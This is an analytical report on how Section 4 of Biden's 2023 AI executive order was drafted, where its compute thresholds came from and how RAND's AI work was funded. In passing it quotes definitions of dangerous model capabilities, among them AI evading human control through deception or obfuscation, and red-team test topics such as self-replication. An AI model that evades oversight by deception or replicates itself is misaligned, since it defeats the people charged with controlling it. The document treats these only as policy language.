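Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, was less worried than Alstott about chatbots and biological weapons. He told the senators that the information was already very easy to get, and that screening DNA and managing the country's genomic data better were probably higher priorities. Section 4.4 deals with both, including a study of the risks of training AI on pathogen data that the government holds or pays for. Alstott's six recommendations do not mention genomic data. Murdick also wanted mandatory reporting of harm caused by AI, but Section 4 does not require it.

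By Cruz's method, Allen and Murdick could also claim to have shaped the order. The method cannot distinguish people who influenced the text from people who held views common among specialists at the time.

### Earlier versions of the same ideas

The White House had been preparing the order for months before the hearing. Its fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced in July 2023 that an order was in development. On 12 September, a week before Alstott testified, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated this. His public testimony therefore cannot have started the process, and parts of Section 4 may already have been drafted. RAND could still have given private advice earlier.

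The companies' commitments are the most likely source of the order's list of tests. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the first seven companies promised in July to red-team new models more powerful than any then available, with particular attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Section 4.2 of the order lists the red-team results that companies had to report until NIST produced its guidance. That list covers the first four subjects in the same sequence, but it limits weapons to biological ones and omits societal risks. Alstott's recommendations mention neither self-replication nor the control of physical systems, so officials are unlikely to have taken the list from his testimony.

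The commitments also cover much of his second and fourth recommendations. The companies promised to restrict access to unreleased model weights, store them securely and guard against theft by insiders. They also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. White House officials described the commitments as a first step toward "binding obligations". A simple explanation for much of Section 4.2 is that officials took the companies' promises and required the largest developers to report on them. The promise of a forum may also have made a safe harbor seem less urgent, though no official has said so.

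The definition of a dual-use foundation model probably came from somewhere else. Also in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued for safety standards, compulsory reporting and possibly licences for the most capable models. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and none gave RAND as an affiliation. One of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities is "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition includes "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

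Two of the paper's other examples, on helping non-experts to make weapons and on offensive cyber capabilities, also have close counterparts in the order's definition, but the fourth, highly persuasive disinformation, does not. If the drafters did work from the paper, they left out the example most relevant to speech, which counts against Cruz's argument that Section 4 was a plan to control what Americans say.

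Matching phrases show which texts a drafter had probably read, but not who the drafter was, since a RAND researcher could have copied them into a draft as easily as a White House official.

Most of Alstott's ideas about AI also appear in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), which Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published five months before the hearing. Muehlhauser proposed tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters, strict security for frontier models, safety tests that included an independent audit, and a narrow antitrust safe harbor for work on safety. These correspond to the first four of Alstott's recommendations, although Muehlhauser did not propose customer checks. He also did not mention gene synthesis. He wrote that the opinions were his and not Open Philanthropy's, and that none of the ideas were original to him. He disclosed that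 he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

This overlap somewhat supports the suspicion that ideas popular at Open Philanthropy reached the White House through RAND, but Biden's omissions are evidence against it. Muehlhauser wanted licences for both clusters and models, export controls on the models themselves, security features in chips, and a way to shut down large clusters in an emergency. Section 4 contains none of these. If officials based the order on his list, they kept the measures that would let the government monitor developers but dropped those that would let it stop them.

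The order does not include licensing, which RAND's president, Matheny, had publicly endorsed. Anderljung and colleagues quote him in a footnote as saying "we need a licensing regime", with rules to prevent developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. He also wanted guarantees of security before anyone deployed them. Alstott, who noted that his own testimony built on what Matheny had earlier told Congress, proposed holding back unsafe models, which is close to licensing in practice. The order left the free sharing of models to a public consultation.

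Some of these ideas had reached the senators before the witnesses spoke. In his opening remarks, Mitt Romney mentioned proposals to have experts test each new generation of AI before its release and to track where powerful chips were made and sent. Hassan went further than any of the witnesses and wanted Congress eventually to require that AI hardware run only systems that were safe by design.

### What remains distinctive to RAND

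Other people also raised every subject that Alstott's list shares with the order, but three features of the overlap fit a RAND contribution better than the rest do.

The order requires companies to report large computing clusters. Alstott had proposed a simple reporting duty, which is closer to this requirement than Muehlhauser's proposal to track chips and license clusters. The companies' commitments did not cover clusters. The order and Alstott's testimony also use the same figure for training compute, but so does the paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

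The order also made a small change to the list of red-team tests. The companies had promised to look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but Section 4.2 covers only biological weapons, and specifically their use "by non-state actors". Alstott stressed that danger most in his testimony. This is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because security officials often use the phrase and Allen also spoke about terrorists and pathogens that day.

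The best evidence of RAND's influence is that Section 4 contains all four subjects that Alstott had put into one short programme: computing clusters, model security, testing and gene synthesis. Muehlhauser's list and the companies' commitments both omit gene synthesis, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend DNA screening only in passing, as something for others to work on. But an official who knew both AI and biosecurity could have combined these subjects without RAND's help. Biden's order required its framework on synthetic DNA to draw on "existing United States Government guidance", so the government was already working on the subject. Matheny and Alstott had also come from White House offices that dealt with such risks, and they may have taken the combination with them to RAND.

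These ideas were common among specialists, but that does not mean they had wide support. Muehlhauser and his colleague Holden Karnofsky gave feedback on the paper that quotes Matheny. Murdick ran the center that Matheny had founded, and both had worked at IARPA, as had Alstott. Agreement among people this closely connected counts for less than if they had reached it separately. The group also included employees of the companies that the order would regulate, so its ideas cannot be credited to RAND or RAND's donor alone.

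Judging by the texts alone, most of Section 4.2 would probably have looked much the same without RAND. The tests and the concern with model weights came from the companies' commitments, the basis for the cloud rules came from Trump's 2021 order, and the definition closely resembles one in a paper that lists no RAND author. RAND's advice is more likely to have affected the reporting of clusters and the detailed provisions on synthetic DNA.

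## Where did the order's computing-power thresholds come from, and what did they do?

No public record shows who chose the three thresholds that determined which companies had to report under Section 4.2, or why. The best known, 10^26 operations to train a model, appears in testimony that RAND's president gave Congress four months before Biden signed the order. But it was also a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest models of 2023. It was so high that few companies, if any, had a finished model to report while the order was in force. Lawmakers have kept using it since Trump revoked the order.

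### The three thresholds

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The order (Federal Register, 2023) measures models by the total number of these operations used to train them, and computing clusters by how many they can perform each second.

| What the threshold covered | Level | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Reports on training plans, ownership and protection of the weights, and red-team results |
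| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same reports |
| Machines in a single data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | A report on the cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

The first threshold was a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or 100 trillion trillion operations. All three thresholds covered operations on both whole numbers and numbers with a decimal point, so a developer could not avoid them by switching between the two.

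The proposed rules on foreign cloud customers had a narrower test. A training run counted only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the third threshold. A customer who split the work between several data centres could have avoided being reported. Cloud companies would also have had trouble knowing in advance which customers to watch. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that customers' operations add up gradually, and that confidentiality terms stop providers from seeing what they are computing.

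All these thresholds were temporary. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with lasting criteria, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those criteria regularly.

The biological threshold fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required at least tens of billions of parameters. Many specialist biology models are much smaller, so a company could have trained one with more than 10^23 operations and still argued that it had nothing to report.

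### How much computing the numbers represent

Developers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26.

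A cluster at the third threshold performs 10^20 operations per second, so it would take 11.6 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run would take 29 days. A cluster just large enough to require reporting would therefore need about a month to train a model that just met its own reporting threshold. The drafters may have calculated one threshold from the other, though nobody has said so.

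The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The same cluster would pass it in 42 minutes at 40 percent of full speed, and a hundred of the leading chips of 2023 would pass it in about a month. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that renting enough chips to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and experiments. That threshold applied to a few of the richest companies in the world. At the same rate, reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could have afforded.

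The order's threshold of 10^26 calculations for a training run is a total, but *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a September 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, describes it as the number of calculations "each second". A machine that fast would be a million times faster than the cluster threshold and could finish a reportable training run in one second.

### How the cluster threshold compares with Alstott's

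In his September 2023 testimony, Alstott had suggested the same threshold of 10^26 operations for models, but for clusters he suggested a threshold of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Comparing this with the order's figure requires knowing a chip's speed, which depends on the format of the numbers it processes. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones. Makers also quote a doubled speed for sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. The order did not specify which speed rating to use.

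| Chip and rating | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Compared with Alstott's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | About 320,000 | 32 times looser |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | About 10^15 | About 100,000 | 10 times looser |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 | About 50,000 | 5 times looser |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit with sparsity | About 4 × 10^15 | About 25,000 | 2.5 times looser |

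The A100 speed is the one Heim and Koessler use, and the H100 speeds are Nvidia's ratings for the standard data-centre version. Most people quote the 16-bit speed, and at that speed the order's threshold is ten times looser than Alstott's. But the order refers to a "theoretical maximum" and includes whole-number operations, so a cautious company might have used a faster rating.

On any of these readings, Biden's threshold covered far fewer clusters. In March 2024, for example, Meta announced two clusters with about 24,600 H100s each. Alstott's threshold would have covered both, while the order's would have just missed them even on the highest rating. On the 16-bit rating, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. Under Alstott's lower threshold, officials would have learned about clusters well before their owners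 could quickly train a reportable model, but many owners with no plans to train one would also have had to report.

The order's requirement to report computing clusters matches RAND's public advice much better than the threshold for reporting them does. If officials took the idea from RAND, someone then changed the threshold's units and level. Commerce Department officials would have been familiar with the new form, because the department's export controls on AI chips had combined processing speed with connection speed since October 2022.

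### Earlier uses of 10^26

In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to the House science committee on 22 June, Matheny (2023) recommended that companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips, more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 billion parameters. This appears to be the earliest public proposal to use 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold.

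Matheny's recommendation is closer to this part of the order than Alstott's later one. Matheny, like the order, used the 10^26 threshold for a duty to report, while Alstott used it for his proposals on security and independent assessment. But Matheny's threshold for computing clusters was about a hundred times stricter than the order's if clusters are rated by their 16-bit performance.

Two weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues used the same number in their paper on frontier AI. They suggested that regulators could treat any broadly capable model above a certain level, "for example" 10^26, as potentially dangerous, and exempt all models below it to spare academics and small developers. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. But they made no definite recommendation, because nobody had a rigorous way to predict which planned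 models would be dangerous. A paper with 24 authors usually takes months to write, so Matheny may not have thought of the number first, even though he used it earlier.

Others had proposed different thresholds. In April 2023 Muehlhauser, at Open Philanthropy, suggested export controls on models trained with as much computing as $1 billion could buy. At Heim and Koessler's later price, that is more than 10^27 operations, over ten times the order's figure. His proposal is evidence that people at RAND's funder favoured compute thresholds, but not that they supplied the one in the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal survey, lists AI labs as well as scholars among the supporters of compute thresholds.

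An unsigned and undated memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, combines several of the same elements. It refers to events of April 2023 as recent, so it probably dates from that spring. It proposes licences for anyone who gathers more than 1,000 advanced chips, and for training runs above 10^27 "bit operations", a level it describes as just beyond the current frontier. The memo does not define that unit, but if it means operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, as in the chip export rules, the limit is about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, slightly below the order's threshold.

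The memo also says that the part of the Defense Production Act on gathering information could be used to make companies report AI hardware and perhaps training runs, and calls this a "novel, though credible" use of the law. Biden relied on the Act about six months later.

Some of the memo's contents also appear in RAND testimony. Matheny gave the same figures, 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters, and a passage in Alstott's testimony about bioweapons, cyberweapons and "other threats not yet conceived" matches one in the memo almost word for word. But the memo does not name its author or recipients. Alstott could have borrowed from someone else's document, or the memo and his testimony could both have drawn on a third, so the memo is not proof of a RAND draft. If its apparent date is right, the memo does show that somebody had combined compute thresholds with the Defense Production Act well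 before the order.

### Why 10^26?

The most likely reason for the number is the size of the largest models at the time. Companies rarely publish their training compute, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Anthropic's Claude 2. By that estimate, GPT-4 used a little over a fifth of the threshold amount. This is consistent with Alstott's description of 10^26 as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

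Heim and Koessler likewise conclude that the order's thresholds were meant for future models. They explain that a threshold just above the frontier focuses on models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, but may miss dangerous models that already exist. Setting the order's thresholds there also had a political advantage, because it put no immediate burden on products already on sale.

This reasoning explains why someone would choose a number in that range, but it doesn't identify who did, because anyone who knew the estimates for GPT-4 and wanted the next power of ten would have arrived at 10^26. Matheny's use of the number is therefore weaker evidence of RAND's influence than a match on an odd number such as 3.7 × 10^25 would be. It is still some evidence, because he combined the number with the duty that Biden adopted before any other known public source did.

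The origin of the biological threshold is even less clear. Neither Matheny nor Alstott proposed a separate figure for biological models, and Anderljung and colleagues didn't either. The memo says only that data useful for designing bioweapons should be dealt with separately.

### The case for measuring compute

Compute is a crude measure of danger, as its defenders admit. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that more training compute tends to reduce a model's loss (the size of its errors on its training task), that lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and that greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is weaker than any one of them. Heim later worked at RAND, but the paper was written before he was listed as having any tie to it.

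They support using training compute as the measure mainly because the alternatives are harder to use. A regulator cannot test a model's abilities before the model exists, but the developer can calculate its training compute from the plans. Companies already do this, since a mistake in planning a large run is expensive. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas a score on a particular test is easier to manipulate. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small firms.

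They conclude from this that governments should use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should get attention and testing, and the test results should determine what safeguards it needs. They argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties. The order did well by that standard, because crossing 10^26 led only to reports. It would be much harder to justify a ban or a licence on the same evidence.

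They were less sure about biology. Researchers had not established that more compute reliably improves specialist biological models, and data quality often matters more. These models also need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover many developers. By July 2024, one model had reached the order's lower threshold, according to an outside estimate.

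### The case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that such thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, and had co-written, with 23 others, the 2023 paper that suggested 10^26. She objected that neither the United States nor the European Union had justified its number. Some known problems, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, get worse as models grow, but they appear in models far below either threshold. In her view, governments had therefore chosen to focus on future models and give less attention to the ones people were using.

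Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But the order's threshold was based on operations, not parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took about five times as much training compute, though it has about 22 times as many parameters. Hooker is still right that the model trained with less compute performed better.

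She also found gaps in how governments define the measure. For example, the rules do not settle whether to count the computing a developer uses to refine a finished model, and a company could exploit that gap. She recommended a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, together with an index of several measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. If officials use a threshold only to decide which developers to talk to, it can misclassify many individual models and still be useful. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, made a similar point in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought the order's basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans, and that compute thresholds were fine for that temporary purpose but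 would not work for rules that imposed real costs.

The dispute is therefore partly about what should happen once a model crosses the threshold. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against treating 10^26 operations as the point where danger begins, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report to the Commerce Department.

### How the measure has held up

In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues had already identified the most obvious weakness of a fixed threshold. Models below it become more capable every year because developers find ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula, based on how new models performed in standard tests. They also noted that somebody could take an open-weight model just below the threshold and train it further. Biden's order required officials to update the thresholds but gave them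 no formula.

Reasoning models created a bigger problem. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computing power used after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Regulators could count the extra computing too, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper also notes that extra computing stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways to use it, so nobody could expect a proportionate gain from simply running a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times longer.

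Heim and Koessler had underestimated this change. They recommended counting only the main training run because later refinement usually used only about 1 percent as much computing. They acknowledged that refinement and similar techniques could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Even a 5-fold gain would make a model of GPT-4's size as capable as an unrefined model at the threshold. But they expected such gains to be gradual and thought the main training run would remain decisive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that events had undermined this assumption by early 2025, and that nearly every major AI regulation depended on it.

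Developers can also get around a threshold by using a large model to teach a smaller one, a process known as distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of a smaller model that is nearly as capable as the large one but falls below the legal limit. Developers can instead adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Spreading a training run over several sites would have got around the order's definition of a cluster as machines in a single data centre, but not its threshold for models.

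More models have since passed the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at about two in April 2025, with about 30 above 10^25. Companies have released several generations of large models since then, so the number above 10^26 is certainly higher now. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25.

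A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and misses smaller models that can do what only the largest once could. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes avoiding this choice by regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. That would suit the order's purpose, since the firms that could afford 10^26 operations in 2023 were few and well known.

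### From the order into later rules

The Commerce Department proposed a lasting version of the reporting requirement in September 2024. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the networking speed required for a cluster to be covered from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have had to report every quarter and include their plans for the following six months. Speed ratings would have excluded sparsity, which settled part of the uncertainty about chip counts. The list of covered activities had no separate threshold for biological models. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

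A week before the revocation, Biden's officials used the same threshold for a much heavier duty. A new export rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger light duties would count against this requirement. The export rule is now defunct too, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. No general federal duty to have models tested has replaced these measures. In August 2026, Sexton wrote in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that vetting of frontier models in the United States was still voluntary.

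The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower than the order's, which covered several models already on the market. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that level is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties go well beyond those in Biden's order, but the Act applies them more flexibly. A developer can try to show that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can extend the duties to a smaller model for other reasons, such as its number of users. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

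California first tried to combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million in a bill called SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, told the Associated Press that the computing threshold was a clear way to leave out models already known to be incapable of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

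A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which again defines a frontier model by 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which partly addresses the problem of reasoning models. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety plans, and developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

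## Who paid for RAND's AI work, and who controlled the money?

Open Philanthropy gave or promised RAND about $56 million between April 2023 and September 2025, and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend most of it. The US government pays for most of RAND's work, and each of these gifts was less than 3 percent of RAND's annual income. But RAND's centres for AI and biosecurity were small and new in 2023, so the money made a much larger difference to them.

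### The gifts

Open Philanthropy's staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, usually provides the money. Grant records list eight gifts to RAND for work on technology or biosecurity.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
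| 2023 | $14 million | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training for specialists |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Further work on emerging technology |
| Late 2024 or 2025 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
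| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the April 2023 gift. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that his team had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House. Muehlhauser also recommended the October gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The $14 million came through a different Open Philanthropy team, led by the biosecurity specialist Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

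The later gifts mostly had the same stated purposes as the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy justified the $2.5 million of 2024 in almost the same words as the first gift, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the list of purposes from October 2023. The $6 million from Open Philanthropy was more focused, because Matheny allocated all of it to the centre that Jeff Alstott had run. The latest known gift is the Canary gift, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which came two months before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

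The October 2023 gift can have paid for little of the work behind the order, though its timing has attracted suspicion. It was awarded in the same month the order was signed, and Biden and his aides were finalising the text by 26 October. The April gift is a more plausible source. It arrived six months before the signing, and part of it went into a fund for informing policymakers about emerging technology, which is close to how RAND later described its help with the order. RAND has not said which budget covered its researchers' time, and general funds or an existing government contract could also have paid for it.

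### Why the totals for 2023 differ

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October, for a total of $16 million. Senator Cruz's letter cited that total, while Politico, according to VentureBeat, put the same two gifts at "more than $15 million".

Neither total includes the biosecurity gift, which brings the year's commitments to $30 million. Omitting the gift made the donor's stake in the order look smaller than it was, because RAND's advice is more likely to have affected the order's provisions on synthetic DNA than most of its other provisions.

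Tax filings give a third figure, because foundations report what they pay each year and often spread a large gift over several years. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of these filings, shows four payments from Good Ventures in 2023 that total $26.7 million. Two of them match the April and October gifts. A $10 million payment may be the first instalment of the $14 million for biosecurity, but the filings cannot confirm this because Good Ventures labelled every payment "general support". Good Ventures paid another $12.7 million in 2024.

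These payments made Good Ventures the largest foundation donor to RAND. The compilation shows $50.0 million in grants from 39 private funders between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of that, or 79 percent, all in 2023 and 2024. Columbia University came second with $3.0 million. The list leaves out individual donors and governments, so it overstates Good Ventures' share of all private money.

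### How much the gifts mattered to RAND

RAND's financial year ends on 30 September. The figures below come from two editions of its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements*, one for 2022 and 2023 and the other for 2024 and 2025. The last column covers only contracts and grants in the United States.

| Financial year | Total revenue | Contracts and grants | Contributions | Federal share of US contracts and grants |
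|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $356.5 million | $382.3 million | $14.8 million | 87% |
| 2023 | $501.7 million | $396.3 million | $74.6 million | 88% |
| 2024 | $510.7 million | $426.5 million | $32.7 million | 89% |
| 2025 | $555.7 million | $426.2 million | $96.7 million | 92% |

In 2022, RAND's total revenue was lower than its revenue from contracts and grants because its investments lost value. About half of the apparent increase in 2023 came from those investments recovering. Most of the rest came from contributions, which rose fivefold in Matheny's first full financial year as president.

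The two technology gifts of 2023 equaled about 3 percent of RAND's revenue that year, and all three gifts about 6 percent. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 310071* shows that RAND spent $299.8 million in federal awards in the 2023 financial year, ten times the three gifts combined. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 352709* gives $315.4 million for the following year. Legis1, which counts receipts instead of spending, puts the federal total for 2024 at $328 million out of $514 million. If RAND's largest funder determined its views, they would be the views of the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

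That comparison is a poor guide to AI funding, however, because an army logistics contract does not pay for a study of AI and pathogens. RAND's accounts report research spending as a single sum, so the AI and biosecurity centres' shares are unknown, but average spending per employee gives a rough sense of scale. RAND's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the 2023 financial year reported expenses of $413.0 million and 2,296 employees, or about $180,000 per person. At that rate, the $14 million for biosecurity would pay for 78 people for a year. The employee count includes part-time staff and people who left, so a full-time researcher costs more, but even at double the rate the gift would pay for 39.

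The Meselson Center had only "a handful of researchers" in December 2023. Nevo told VentureBeat that it was RAND's youngest centre and had the funding to grow. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the centre and Nevo's report on protecting model weights. A donor who supplied 6 percent of RAND's revenue could therefore have supplied most of the budget for the few people who worked on the subjects in Section 4.

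Other donors also helped RAND expand in this direction. RAND (2024) announced that it had raised more than $466 million in a fundraising campaign, during which it set up a research division called Global and Emerging Risks and 18 new centres, institutes and chairs. Some large donors remain unidentified. According to RAND, a single donor accounted for about 68 percent of pledged but unpaid contributions at the end of September 2025. That is roughly $35 million, far more than the entire Canary gift, so the donor is either Open Philanthropy, through pledges not listed above, or somebody else.

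### How a discretionary gift works

Clients usually pay RAND to produce a specific study. The contract sets out the research, the stages of work and the date of the final report, and RAND fulfills it by delivering that report.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to RAND worked similarly. Vermont's legislature had ordered a report on the consequences of legalising marijuana but had not funded it. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, RAND researcher Beau Kilmer estimated that a useful study would cost at least $123,000. State officials found $20,000, and in July 2014 Good Ventures agreed to pay the remaining $103,000. The grant covered one report, due by 15 January 2015. The funder was open about wanting to influence policy in Vermont and elsewhere, but it left the content to the researchers.

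Open Philanthropy gave RAND the 2023 gifts "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny, who then divided the money among programmes. Nothing in the published descriptions required him to produce a particular report, and a donor who wanted a certain clause in the executive order would have had no contractual right to ask for it.

This arrangement let Matheny hire people and open a centre before any agency had asked for the work, and his researchers could answer an official's question without waiting for a contract. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, and AI policy in early 2023 fit that description well. But the arrangement also gave Matheny's judgement of what was important more weight than it would have had if agencies had commissioned the studies.

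Open Philanthropy still had influence. Its staff knew Matheny's interests when they chose him, published the purposes he had picked, and could decide whether to give again. They gave again repeatedly, for much the same programmes. Matheny had the right to spend the first gift on something else, such as housing research, but RAND might not have received a second if he had.

RAND's accounts leave some doubt about whether donors restricted how it could use the money. Accountants treat a gift as restricted only if the donor limits it to a time or purpose, so a purpose chosen by management doesn't count. RAND's unrestricted contributions rose from $0.4 million in the 2022 financial year to $32.4 million in 2023, then fell to $3.8 million in 2024. The three gifts of 2023 total $30 million, so they would fit within the 2023 figure if RAND recorded October's gift when the donor promised it, before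 the financial year ended. If RAND recorded it in October, which fell in the 2024 financial year, most of it must have been recorded as restricted or under another heading, because it was nearly three times that year's unrestricted total. RAND doesn't name the donors in these accounts, so neither reading is certain.

### Trustees, conflict rules and review

A board of trustees oversees RAND and its president. On its tax return for the 2023 financial year, RAND reported 24 voting members, 18 of them independent. For tax purposes, "independent" broadly means that the organisation does not employ the trustee or have significant business dealings with the trustee or their family. An independent trustee can still sympathise with a donor or belong to the same movement. The independent majority means that RAND's own executives did not control the board, but it is not evidence of how closely the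 trustees watched Matheny's use of discretionary money.

In a standard research integrity statement printed in its reports, RAND says it trains staff to avoid conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires people to disclose them. It also commits to naming the funders of published research. RAND lists campaign donors by how much they gave, and Open Philanthropy published its gifts to RAND on its own website. Anyone could therefore have learned that Open Philanthropy was paying for technology policy work at RAND, which weakens any suggestion that the two hid the relationship.

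*Philanthropically Supported Research* states that RAND's findings rest on data and evidence and so do not necessarily reflect donors' preferences. But RAND says that requests from clients and grant-makers largely determine its topics, and donors can influence policy through topics alone. If a foundation pays for ten studies of AI and bioweapons and nobody pays for a study of AI in tenant screening, officials will hear more about bioweapons, even if every finding is honest.

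RAND also says it does not advocate specific policies. That is hard to reconcile with its spokesperson's statement that RAND gave the White House "initial recommendations" for the order, unless "advocate" means campaigning in public. RAND researchers routinely end their reports with recommendations, and officials hire them partly for that reason.

The main safeguard for RAND's published work is its quality assurance process, in which other experts review a report before it appears. They can catch weak arguments and claims that go beyond the data. This process could have helped with the executive order only if someone applied it to what RAND staff sent the White House. A researcher may email an official a suggested definition without consulting a reviewer, and outsiders can't check unpublished text. Unlike a published report, an email also need not name who funded the work.

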